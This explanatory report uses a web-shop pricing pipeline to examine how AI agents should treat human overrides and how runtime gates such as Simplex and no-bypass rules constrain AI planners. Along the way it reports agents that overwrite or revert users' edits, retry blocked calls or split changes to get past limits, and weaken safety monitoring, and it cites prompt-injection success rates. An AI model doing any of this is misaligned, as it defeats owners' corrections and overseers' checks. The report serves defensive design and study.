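Some actions are harmless to repeat, a property programmers call idempotence. Setting the kettle's price to €33 twice leaves it at €33, but raising it by 10% twice takes it from €30 to €36.30. Where possible, the price agent's tool should therefore accept only a final price, not a percentage change.

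The harness must also record whether a person stopped the run on purpose. Joshi warns that a marker left by a crash can remain after a deliberate stop, causing the next restart to continue work the person had ended. Process plants avoid the equivalent problem by keeping a tripped valve shut until someone resets it.

### Resuming after the owner changes a price

A toaster costs the shop €28, so at the target margin of 30% it sells for €40. The owner pauses the pipeline, cuts the price to €30 to match a rival and presses Resume. The margin is now €2 on a €30 sale, or about 6.7%. The pipeline's next step depends on which values it saved and which it reads again.

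| What the pipeline does on resuming | What happens to the price |
|---|---|
| Replays its saved plan | Returns to €40 at once |
| Rereads the price but keeps the 30% target | Returns to €40 over several changes |
| Rereads the price and uses a 6.7% target for the toaster | Stays at €30 while the cost is €28 |

In the first case, the saved plan includes a tool call that sets the toaster's price to €40, and the harness resends it. The shop's 10% limit on price changes would block this increase of a third only if the harness checks the call against the current price. If the harness relies on the check the call passed before the pause, the resent call immediately overwrites the owner's price.

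In the second case, the harness discards the saved call and reads the price from the catalogue. The orchestrator now has the correct price, but the margin is far below its target, so it starts raising the price again. If it makes one change a day and stays within the 10% limit, it writes €33, €36.30, €39.93 and finally €40. Every change passes the check, and the owner may take longer to notice these small increases than a sudden jump.

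Changing the toaster's target to 6.7% avoids both problems, but it holds the margin constant, not the price. If the supplier raises the cost to €29.40, the pipeline will raise the price to €31.50. An owner who wants to charge €30 whatever the cost needs to lock the price against changes by the pipeline, which is the closest equivalent to leaving a pump in manual. The new target must also apply only to the toaster. If the owner lowers the target for the whole shop, the pipeline will also move the price of the kettle, which costs the shop €21, toward €22.50.

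Tracking, which makes an idle controller follow the command actually in use, fixes only the fault in the first case. In the shop, the pipeline would read the current price before resuming and discard any saved call calculated from an older one. Tracking does not help in the second case, where the pipeline has the right price but still has a target that the owner no longer wants. The same problem occurs in a process plant when an operator moves a valve without changing the setpoint.

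The harness could also copy setpoint tracking by calculating a new target of 6.7% from the owner's price. This would suit an owner who plans to match the rival indefinitely, but it would be wrong if the €30 was a weekend offer or a typing error for €39. A resume screen where the owner enters how long the new price should last could remove the need to guess.

### Why nobody can back-calculate a context

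With the tank's valve at 65, a single equation gave the integral term of 61 that the controller needed for a smooth return. The pipeline's nearest equivalent to that term is the model's context, the text that the harness sends with each request, including the prompt, earlier messages, tool results and any saved notes. No known formula gives the context that will make the model propose €30 for the toaster. An engineer could try adding sentences until the model proposed that price, but sentences with very different meanings might all work. The table shows what a model that correctly followed each sentence would do if the supplier then raised the cost by €1.40.

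| Sentence added to the context | Price now | Price after the cost rises by €1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| "Match the rival's price of €30." | €30 | €30 |
| "Aim for a margin of 6.7% on the toaster." | €30 | €31.50 |
| "The price list is wrong. The toaster costs €21." | €30 | €32 |

Getting the right price today therefore doesn't determine what the pipeline will do tomorrow. With the tank's controller, by contrast, only one value of the integral term gives 65, and that value also determines how the controller will respond to every later level. A model may also give different answers to the same context, so a successful experiment guarantees nothing about the next run.

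Writing 61 into the controller's memory replaces the 40, but adding a sentence about €30 to a conversation leaves all the earlier reasoning for €40 in place, and the model has to reconcile the two. Starting a new conversation removes the old reasoning but also loses useful facts, such as which of the 200 prices the agent has already updated.

A sensible compromise is to start a new conversation and have the harness supply the current prices and targets and a list of completed actions. The targets should come from a settings file or database, not from the model's summary of the old conversation. Joshi found signs that such a summary can drop a decision a person made by clicking an option, because the harness had stored the click as a tool result. If ordinary code also calculates each price from the cost and the target, the owner can work out in advance what prices a target of 6.7% will produce.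 The model would then only have to read the suppliers' price lists, though it could still pick the wrong column.

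## Recognising a human correction in an AI pipeline

The shop's owner paused the pipeline before cutting the toaster's price, so the harness could clearly tell that a person had stepped in. People often make changes without pausing first. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of the sessions in a collection of real work with coding agents. If the owner types a new price into the catalogue while the pipeline is running, the harness has to work out whether the edit is an override. A car can detect an override from steering torque, but a file edit has no obvious equivalent.

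### Three edits to a price list

Suppose the pipeline is partway through pricing 200 products when the owner makes three changes.

| Edit | Size | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle from €35 to €32 | One digit | The pipeline leaves the kettle's price alone |
| Toaster from €40 to €39.99 | One cent | The pipeline ends every price in .99 |
| A copy of the list with every price cut by 20% | 200 prices | The pipeline ignores the copy and carries on |

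The kettle's new price is an order, the toaster's is a suggestion, and the copied list is separate work. Size is a badly misleading guide to these edits, since the one-cent change should affect the whole list and the change to 200 prices should affect nothing. The typed digits also don't show how strongly the owner feels, because an owner who is set on the kettle's new price types the same two digits as one who is trying it out.

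Another agent could also have made any of these edits. If the shop has a promotions agent, that agent might set the kettle's price to €32. The harness can identify who made a change if every person and agent writes through a separate account, but the account doesn't show the reason for the change.

Repeating a correction is probably the closest equivalent to effort. If the pipeline replaces the owner's price of €32 with €35 and the owner types €32 again, the second edit is good evidence of disagreement, and the harness could then hold the price. But this rule doesn't protect the first correction, and an owner who doesn't check the catalogue again will never make a second.

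A chat message can at least state what the owner wants. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during web tasks with messages that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Most models almost never reached the right goal without these messages, but Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six, reached it in more than half of the tasks when it received them. Messages can still be ambiguous. "The kettle looks expensive" might be an order to cut the price or a request to check the cost.

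### How agents treat edits they did not make

In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reports that whenever they changed files while the coding agent Codex was working, it restored the earlier versions as "clean up". This single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. Another member suggested letting the agent work on a separate copy and merging the results later, which prevents the clash but also rules out correcting the agent as it works.

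Tan and colleagues tested nine models by changing code that an agent was repairing and telling the agent that the user had made the change. The changes were deliberately wrong, so the agent had to rework them to finish the task. In a sample of runs, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the last edit 90% of the time and GLM 5.1 did so 60% of the time, so one model may defer to an edit that another rejects. Tan and colleagues also examined runs that failed on tasks the models had previously solved, and 63% of these ended with the user's faulty code still in place. The test can't show whether GPT 5.5 would also reject a correct edit, which is the greater worry for the shop's owner.

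*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on legitimate changes, including edits by users and colleagues, revised goals and changes to the agent's tools. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% when nothing changed to 25% when something did. An agent failed if it finished the task but destroyed valid work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used a feature that a colleague had just added, then deleted it while fixing the original problem, though all 39 of the original tests still passed. Kimi K3 scored 63.5% on direct edits by the user, but all 17 systems scored zero when information they had relied on went out of date, as happens when the owner changes a price after the pipeline has read it.

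*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) found that agents taking turns on the same code overwrote each other's work more often when they could see an edit history of who had changed what. Transcripts suggest that an agent often mistook its predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at its own task. A label naming the shop's owner might influence an agent more than one naming another agent, but the pipeline would still need a statement of the edit's purpose.

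### Designers and an agent on one canvas

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what people expect when they edit an agent's work in progress. In the first study, 10 professional designers worked with an AI agent on a shared canvas in the design program Figma, where they could watch its every step. Seeing the work take shape made them want to join in. However, the agent tracked changes to the canvas without distinguishing its own from the designer's, and it sometimes reversed or misread the designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

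The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo. After each round of actions, Cleo compares what its tools reported doing with what is now on the canvas, and attributes any difference to the user. It then decides whether to change its plan, under instructions not to undo the user's changes unless asked and to "keep the plan unchanged" when in doubt.

On the price list, these rules would protect the €32 kettle and the copied list but probably miss the hint in €39.99. Cleo's way of identifying the user's edits also depends on only two parties making changes, so in the shop it would attribute the promotions agent's changes to the owner.

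Twelve designers used Cleo for two web-design tasks, then returned on another day to watch recordings of themselves and explain their actions. Son and colleagues analysed 255 turns, each consisting of the agent's full response to one request. Designers worked alongside the agent in 34% of turns, gave it new spoken instructions or tasks in 27% and stopped it in 7%. In most turns they also spent some time watching it or doing something else. When they worked alongside it, how the agent should respond depended on what they were doing.

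| What the designer did | What the agent should do | Equivalent edit in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an element to demonstrate what they wanted | Adopt the change, perhaps for similar elements too | Toaster at €39.99 |
| Copied unfinished work and developed the copy | Carry on with the original | Copied list |
| Finished a part the agent had not reached | Leave that part to the designer | Kettle at €32, if the owner got there first |

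Designers tended to edit directly when they had no other work and found it easier to show a change than to describe it, as with the spacing between elements. They gave spoken instructions when they had work of their own and expected the agent to understand. Some stopped the agent because they didn't know how else to intervene, so a person who presses the Stop button may have preferred to correct the agent.

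Many interventions weren't complaints. People acted because the task had been misunderstood in 11% of turns and because the work was poor in 15%, but in another 15% they wanted to see or use results early. A designer may copy half-finished work because they like it, whereas a driver who pushes firmly on the steering wheel usually wants a different path.

Son and colleagues suggest watching for signs that a person is about to intervene. If the user has the agent's current work in view and moves the cursor towards something editable, the agent could finish its step and pause. This is the nearest equivalent to a driver's hand settling on the steering wheel. They have not tested the suggestion, and watching the agent closely does not always mean that a person is about to intervene, since some designers did so only to learn what it could do. Several wanted a more explicit signal, such as dragging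 the agent's on-screen figure away from their work.

The study covers only 12 people over two days, and a wrong guess in their work was easy to undo. In the shop, a wrong guess can reach customers before the owner notices it.

### Orders that the planner cannot write

In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the guessing by giving the supervisor a separate channel for orders. The supervisor fills in fixed fields, such as the item affected and how long the order lasts. The channel uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools, but only the supervisor's interface may call the tools that issue orders. The planning model can read the orders but can't add, change or delete them. This protection depends on the server checking credentials correctly. A supervisor who stays logged in, as some did at the Institute plant,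 would weaken it.

Tran and colleagues designed the system for a model that assigns jobs to robots. It has three classes of order.

| Class | Robot example | Possible use in the shop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs | Hold the kettle at €32 | When the supervisor lifts it or its job is complete |
| Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so treat it as urgent | Price the toasters first | When the job, or every job of that type, is complete |
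| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | Change one price at a time | After a set number of planning cycles, or at the end of the mission |

Constraints outrank priorities, which outrank strategies. A constraint can be hard or soft, and the model may break a soft one only if no other assignment is possible.

The software repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

1. If the supervisor has submitted an order, the server checks the sender's credential and every field. An order to hold a price without naming a product fails here, and the model never receives it.
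2. The software adds a valid order to the list. It removes any earlier order of the same class for the same item, so "hold the kettle at €33" replaces "hold the kettle at €32".
3. It sorts the list by class, with constraints first.
4. It builds the prompt from the standing instructions, the list of orders, the current state of the world and the history of past actions.
5. The model reads the prompt and replies with tool calls.
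6. The software removes constraints and priorities whose job is complete. It takes one off the count of each strategy that has a limited number of cycles, and removes the strategy when the count reaches zero.

The orders go into every prompt, so they don't get buried in an old part of the conversation. The fixed fields also prevent some mistakes, but only mistakes of form, so an order to hold the kettle's price at €3.20 would pass every check even if that price were wrong.

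Tran and colleagues argue that fixed rules resolve conflicts between orders without any judgement by the model. This is true when a new order replaces an old one in step 2. But the ranking sorts orders without deleting any, so if a constraint contradicts a strategy, the model receives both and still has to apply the ranking itself.

### Latched and expiring orders

A latched order stays in force until somebody lifts it, like a pump switch left in Hand. Tran and colleagues first describe constraints as latched, but step 6 of their algorithm also deletes a constraint when its job is complete. If the shop's job is today's price update, the order to hold the kettle at €32 would disappear this evening, and tomorrow's run could raise the price.

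Latched orders have the opposite problem. They can outlast the reason for them if nobody withdraws them. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of a job. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. Where they conflicted, the agents followed the existing code only about 4% of the time. One agent, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. One extra sentence of instruction raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91%.

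The strategy class avoids this by expiring automatically, so a busy supervisor doesn't have to remember to cancel it. A strategy set for three cycles applies to exactly three plans. Counting cycles might suit robots that replan at a steady rate, but the shop's orchestrator replans whenever a price change fails, so three cycles could pass within a minute. For a weekend offer, the owner needs an order that ends at a stated time.

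Whether an order latches or expires should depend on which mistake would be worse. Car rules make a similar distinction, since speed control stays off after the driver brakes but can resume after the driver accelerates. If the owner has frozen a price because the supplier's list is wrong, the order should latch, and the shop's main screen should keep showing it. If a discount is only for the weekend, the order should lapse on Monday so that the shop doesn't keep selling toasters at €30 until someone notices.

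### Nine models and eight scenarios

Tran and colleagues tested the system with nine models directing simulated robots in eight scenarios, each targeting a particular planning mistake. In the baseline condition the model received no order, and in the other it received the relevant order before making its first plan. They ran each condition five times. The table counts how many models did better or worse with the order.

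| Scenario | Class of order | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Urgent task far away | Priority | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Robots bunched in one zone | Strategy | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Urgent task and zones together | Priority and strategy | 1 | 0 |
| 4. New task appears during the run | Priority | 6 | 2 |
| 5. Task in a sealed room | Constraint | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Robots with different abilities | Constraint | 1 | 3 |
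| 7. Narrow corridor | Strategy | 2 | 4 |
| 8. Tasks needing several robots | Strategy | 2 | 3 |

Of the results, 18 improved, 13 got worse and 40 stayed the same, often because the model was already succeeding. Some changes were very large. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.00 to 1.00 in scenario 2, where the robots had to spread across both zones. ASI1 fell from 0.80 to 0.00 in scenario 4, where it had to redirect a robot to a new task, and from 1.00 to 0.00 in scenario 8.

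The clearest benefit came in scenario 5, where the order supplied a fact missing from the model's view of the world. Orders about how to coordinate the robots in scenarios 7 and 8 did more harm than good. The losses in scenario 6 fit this pattern less well, since those orders were also constraints, but each affected model dropped only from 1.00 to 0.88.

These counts omit DeepSeek-R1's result in scenario 7, where the model used up its limit of 4,096 output tokens before assigning a single robot, because the orders and the task list had lengthened its reasoning. An order meant to correct a planner can therefore prevent it from producing a plan. Scenario 7 also had the largest reduction in prompt length, 38% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.57, so the shorter prompt is not much of an advantage.

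Five runs per condition is a small sample, and the success rates are published without any measure of variation between runs. Rates such as 0.43 and 0.88 appear to be shares of the tasks completed, such as 3 out of 7 and 7 out of 8, because they can't be fractions of five runs. Several of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

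The baseline is a bigger problem, because comparing an order with no order shows whether the extra information helped, but not whether the fixed fields and the separate channel made any difference. A fairer test would have compared the order with the same instruction sent as an ordinary chat message. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for the channel rests more on its design, which keeps out malformed and unauthorised orders, than on these results.

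### A recorded order and a yielding motor

The channel guarantees that a valid order is on record and in the prompt. It doesn't guarantee that the model will obey. Tran and colleagues place the orders early in the prompt because they expect models to give early text more weight, but Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that this often fails. They gave 14 open-weight models instructions that contradicted each other and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When one instruction came first in the system prompt and another came later, the first won this often:

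| Model family | Share won by the first instruction |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 63% and 76% |

These shares leave out replies that followed neither instruction. In the shop's case, the prompt might start with the owner's order to hold the kettle at €32 and later include a supplier's file that recommends €35. Placing the owner's order last made Qwen 3 follow it more often, but an attacker's text would benefit from the same position. Explicit rankings weren't reliable either. No model respected even two declared priority levels in 95% of usable replies, which is a poor sign for a system with three classes. The models also mentioned the conflict or hedged about it in fewer than 3% of replies, so the owner would rarely learn that a model hadn't followed an order.

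Laddha and colleagues used short, artificial instructions and only open-weight models. Other tests also find large differences between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system prompt, those that favour the user and those for which the channel makes no difference. In the more encouraging *IH-Benchmark* (2026), 32 model configurations kept a system rule 83–86% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it. But a pipeline may replan many times. If the model obeyed the kettle order 85% of the time and each plan were an independent trial, it would have only a 44% chance of obeying in five plans in a row.

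In lane keeping, the steering motor is designed to yield once the driver's torque passes the threshold, whatever the controller calculates. Structured Authority Injection leaves the planner's commands connected to the robots and adds the supervisor's order to the planner's input. The equivalent in a car would be to send the lane-keeping controller a signal that the driver wants to turn left, but leave the motor at full strength.

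A typed order has one advantage over a chat message: ordinary code can read it. If the record contains a product, a price and an end time, the harness can compare them with each tool call and refuse to write €35 for the kettle, even if the model has ignored the order. The owner needn't fill in a form for every correction, because the harness could turn an edit from the owner's account into an order and ask only for the end time.

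## Checks between an AI planner and its tools

The harness is ordinary code between the planner and the catalogue, and it rejects a price of €35 for the kettle when the owner has ordered €32. It can also check every tool call against limits the owner set in advance, and hand over to something simpler when a call fails the check. Control engineers have used this arrangement since the 1990s for controllers too complicated to verify. Recent theory gives the conditions under which the check keeps the system safe, whatever the planner does.

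### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

The arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A primary controller performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. A monitor checks for an approaching violation, a backup controller calculates a safe command, and decision logic selects which command reaches the equipment. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

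The switch has to happen early, like the gas vessel's trip, and the margin must also cover the time between checks. If the tank's level can rise by 2 points a minute, the check runs once a minute, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, the logic has to switch at 94% or lower to prevent an overflow. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states the same requirement for monitors around language models.

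Engineers differ on how much of this they need to verify in advance. The classical approach puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the decision logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design in which even the backup may be wrong. The decision module checks the backup's planned sequence of commands while the system runs, and stores sequences from earlier steps to fall back on. In simulation, the method kept a group of F-16s apart, using collision-avoidance logic encoded in neural networks. But it depends on a model that can predict what each sequence will do, and the web shop has no such model of its customers, so a simple fallback checked beforehand suits the shop better.

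### Limits on the kettle's price

Suppose the shop's owner sets three limits. A new price must be within 10% of the current one, leave a margin of at least 20%, and leave a margin of no more than 35%. The kettle costs €21 and sells for €30. The first limit allows €27.00 to €33.00 and the other two together allow €26.25 to €32.30, so the gate accepts anything from €27.00 to €32.30. If the orchestrator proposes €31, the harness writes that price, but if the orchestrator proposes €35, the fallback takes over.

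Taking the kettle off sale is a safer fallback than leaving the price alone and telling the owner. Leaving the price alone is usually harmless, but if the supplier has raised the cost to €33, the shop loses €3 on every kettle it sells at €30. With the kettle off sale, the shop loses only the sales it would have made. The gate also has to keep this fallback available. If a pipeline tool can promise customers a price for a month, the gate should refuse that call even at €31, because the shop could no longer withdraw the offer.

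The gate could change €35 to €32.30 instead of rejecting it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* uses "validator" for a check that rejects a contribution and "filter" for one that alters the action. A filter lets the work continue, but the harness must report the price it wrote back to the model, or the next plan will start from €35.

### When the planner can be replaced

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when a safety argument about the gate holds despite any change to the generator, the paper's term for whatever proposes the actions. In the shop, the generator is the orchestrator together with the price agent.

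Their no-bypass rule says what reaches the actuator at each step. If A is the set of actions the gate has certified and g is the generator's proposal, then:

executed action = g if g is in A, and the fallback otherwise

The generator must be able to reach the actuator only through the check, and nothing it supplies may add actions to A. A rule that skips the check whenever the generator reports high confidence would break this condition, because the generator could report high confidence every time. A rule that lets the generator only remove actions from A is harmless.

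The gate also has to certify A as a whole. Let V be the set of actions that are acceptable in the true state and leave the fallback available. The gate fails if A contains even one action outside V. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case chance of executing a bad proposal, over all possible generators, equals the chance that the gate fails. This is because a bad proposal can get through only if A contains a bad action, and whenever A does, some generator would propose it.

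Over T steps, the chance of breaking the safety requirement is then limited by a sum:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α is an upper limit on the chance that the certified set contains a bad action at a given step, and η is the residual risk that the design-time argument for the fallback is wrong. Suppose the shop makes 200 price decisions a day, α is 1 in 100,000 for each, and η is 1 in 1,000. The bound for the day is 0.002 + 0.001, or 0.3%. If both risks recur every day, the cumulative bound passes 100% within a year and no longer limits the risk.

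Fixed rules help here because they add no random error of their own. When ordinary code calculates the permitted range from the cost and the current price, the range can be wrong only if the gate's information is wrong. Wan and colleagues then replace the whole sum with Γ, the chance that the gate's estimate of the state is ever wrong during the period, so the bound becomes Γ + η. When the gate has complete information about the state, as in classical Simplex, the bound is η.

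The bound does not depend on the generator, so it would stay the same if a model provider updated the model overnight or an attacker took control of it halfway through the price list. The gas vessel's risk calculation, by contrast, depended on how often the controller drove the pressure up. Wan and colleagues avoid that dependence by assuming the worst proposal at every step, which makes their bound pessimistic for an ordinary planner. The planner still determines how often the fallback takes over, so a poor one can leave the shop safe but its prices out of date.

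### What retries do to a 5% error rate

Many gates test each proposal separately instead of certifying a set. Suppose the shop's gate uses a statistical test to judge whether a price will lose money, and the test wrongly admits 5% of bad prices. A planner whose first price fails will normally try another. If every price it tries is bad and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after k tries is:

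1 − 0.95^k

| Tries | Independent errors | Worst possible pattern of errors | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

A planner can beat the test without trying to if it keeps proposing different prices, as a replanning orchestrator is designed to do. The 5% is the risk for one price, but the owner needs to know the risk for a whole session of attempts.

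Agents do retry blocked calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based gate on calls from five Qwen models doing simulated customer service. When the gate returned only a notice that a call had not been executed, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 forbidden actions. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, the same model made 144 blocked calls while attempting 104 forbidden actions.

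Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured the harm that follows a refusal. Their agent worked at a command line while a second model scored the risk of each command. Two gates, one stricter than the other, refused high-scoring commands and let the agent try again. They defined harm as executing a command that broke the test's policy. With no gate, the agent did this in about 34% of episodes.

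| Gate | Harm if a refusal ended the episode | Measured harm with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Stricter | 10.0% | 16.5% |

Zhao and colleagues decided in advance to approve a gate only if harm was at most 25%. If they had treated refusals as stops, they would have approved the looser gate, which failed in live runs.

A cap on retries limits the damage. *OSGuard* (2026) allows three proposals at each state, which at a 5% error rate gives the 14% in the table. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a call that uses up its retries is permanently blocked, and a person receives the full history. The cap has to cover all attempts at the same goal. If the count resets when the orchestrator replans, the orchestrator can make far more than three attempts.

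The planner can't get past a fixed price range by resubmitting the same price. It can still get past the 10% limit by splitting a change into smaller ones, as happened with the toaster's daily rises, but the 35% margin limit stops the kettle's price at €32.30 because that limit is based on cost, not the previous price. OpenAI described a case in July 2026 in which a model worked around a scanner by taking steps that could each look acceptable.

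### Safe and unsafe states that look alike

The price range is only as accurate as the cost used to calculate it. At €28, the kettle earns a 25% margin if it costs €21, but only 12.5% if it costs €24.50. Suppose the cost agent misreads the list and reports €21 when the true cost is €24.50. If the gate has no other source for the cost, it can't detect the error, so if it would accept €28 for a kettle that really costs €21, it will accept €28 here too.

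Wan and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In this formula, α is the chance that the gate certifies something bad in the unsafe state, and β is the chance that it refuses the good action in the safe state. δ measures how much the evidence differs between the two states, from 0 when it is identical to 1 when it never overlaps. With identical evidence, a gate that accepts €28 in 95% of the safe cases has a β of 0.05, so its α is at least 0.95. If the gate also reads past invoices and this raises δ to 0.7, the smallest possible α falls to 0.25, which is still far too high for a reliable gate.

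These failure rates apply only within the unsafe state, so rare misreadings still cause few bad prices overall. If the agent misreads one list in a thousand, an α of 0.95 gives roughly one bad certification per thousand lists. A better decision rule in the gate can't improve on this if the safe and unsafe states produce the same evidence.

The owner can rule out the ambiguity beforehand, for example by requiring suppliers to send a product code with every cost. The owner can also accept only prices that are right in every state the gate can't exclude.

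| Possible cost of the kettle | Prices within all three limits |
|---|---|
| €21.00 | €27.00 to €32.30 |
| €24.50 | €30.63 to €33.00 |
| Either €21.00 or €24.50 | €30.63 to €32.30 |
| Either €21.00 or €28.00 | None |

In the third row, the gate can approve €31 whichever cost is correct. In the last row, no price is safe under both costs, so only the fallback remains. The shop has to take the kettle off sale until somebody checks the invoice, because leaving it at €30 would give a margin below 7% if the cost is €28.

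### How well AI pipelines meet the conditions

The shop's gate is easy to specify because a price is a number. Requests to most tools are harder to sort into good and bad. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for 43 customer-service tools in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their gate's decisions match the rules. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it.

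The proof doesn't cover whether the rules are complete or correct. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of each company policy that a tool check can enforce. In a separate test with hostile instructions, 13% of the calls the gate stopped used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands. Blocking every such call is safe but rules out a great deal of legitimate work. The gate also can't stop harm contained in the agent's reply to a customer. Such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

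Some commands are dangerous only in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs disk space and deletes a folder called "active", taking the name to mean backups in progress. The folder holds the only backups that can restore the database. The agent has permission to delete files there and the command is correctly written, so a rule about permissions and syntax lets it through.

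Actions that are harmless individually can still add up to a failure. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that agents calculated an average correctly, then repeated the calculation until they ran out of turns. A gate that checks calls one at a time would pass each of these and never hand over to the fallback. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, but a limit on repeated calls is easy to add.

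The gate's information about the state matters as much as its rules. Sankar and colleagues' gate reads the company's database directly and ignores claims in tool outputs, so a planted note saying the customer has already agreed has no effect. If a required fact is missing, the gate blocks the action. The check on consent is weaker, because another program has to turn a conversation into a record that the customer said yes. In the experiments, a model did this and sometimes made mistakes.

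For a physical process, the gate needs to know much more. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a way to evaluate a language model's advice about a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Each proposed action has to pass five checks in turn:

- The record of the action is complete and valid.
- The evidence behind it is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
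- The model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action.
- The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action that fails any check gets no score, so a good explanation can't make up for a missing permission. The model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling and still fail because it relied on a suspect flow meter. Its authority can shrink during an emergency, but its own output can't expand that authority. The model also can't shorten the period over which the evaluator checks the consequences. These rules serve the same purpose as Wan and colleagues' ban on letting the generator widen the certified set.

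*ADMITBench* runs offline and reports no results for any model, so it is evidence of what a gate has to know, but not that such a gate works. Engineers must write a profile of each plant by hand, and Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong limit can produce a misleading verdict. They have published two profiles, both written within their own project. A web shop could write its three price limits in an afternoon, but writing a plant's profile would take about as much work as a hazard study.

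Many AI pipelines have no fallback beyond refusing. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, refusing with an explanation lowered task completion only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%. In the test with hostile instructions, the gate could approve almost nothing except reading. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Like a pump left in Off, a travel agent that can't book a flight is safe but can't do its job. Telecom tasks, which rarely needed to change anything, were unaffected.

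*ADMITBench* gives models credit for holding, verifying or escalating when the evidence or their authority is insufficient, but it also checks for unsafe delay. A reactor that is losing its cooling may be more dangerous after ten minutes of waiting than after a mediocre decision, so in that case the fallback has to be a controller that acts.

The no-bypass rule is probably the easiest condition for a pipeline to break. A shell command can reach the catalogue without using the price tool, and a second account can issue discount codes. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

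Separate gates on separate routes don't fully solve this. Suppose one gate allows the price agent to cut the kettle's price to €27, and another allows the promotions agent to issue a 10% discount code. Each decision is within its own limits, but a customer with the code pays €24.30, which leaves a margin of under 14%. Wan and colleagues' theorem covers a single gate on a single path, and they say the calculation would have to be redone for several. The shop could avoid the problem by routing both agents' decisions through one gate that checks the final price.

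### One gate or three

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checking can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot sets off, a check on the plan can reject a visit during rest hours. The robot can learn that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure only after sensing the building, and it can see a resident step into the corridor only while moving. They assign each kind of check to its own layer.

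The shop has a milder version of the problem. At 9:00 the gate approves a price rise from €30 to €32. At 9:05 the owner cuts the price to €25, and at 9:06 the approved write sets it to €32, a 28% increase. The approval was correct when the gate gave it. Sankar and colleagues tie a customer's consent to a particular version of the database, so a confirmation becomes invalid when the relevant data changes.

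A single gate that runs immediately before the write, with fresh data, would also catch this. Bensalem and colleagues reply that a component that checks intent, surroundings and motion at the proper times already contains all three layers. Their disagreement with Wan and colleagues is therefore partly about whether to count such a gate as one layer or three. Wan and colleagues' gate makes a new decision at every step, using whatever it has observed by then. The three-layer argument does rule out approving a plan once and then letting it run unchecked.

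For three layers that work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, one of Bensalem and colleagues' bounds is:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the layers fail independently. The gas vessel's layers gave much stronger protection because any one of them could prevent a burst. Here each layer does a different job and all three have to succeed, so adding a layer doesn't make up for a bad one.

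The two papers also give different advice about replacing the model. Bensalem and colleagues say the layers' probabilities must be estimated again from new runs, while Wan and colleagues say no new safety argument is needed. Both can be right. A measured success rate describes the proposals one particular model made, and a new model will make different ones. A worst-case bound also covers the new model's proposals, but only if the gate meets all the conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that merely announcing a gate in the agent's prompt changed how often the agent gave up, so an owner whose gate relies on measured rates should test again after every update.

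### Language models as judges

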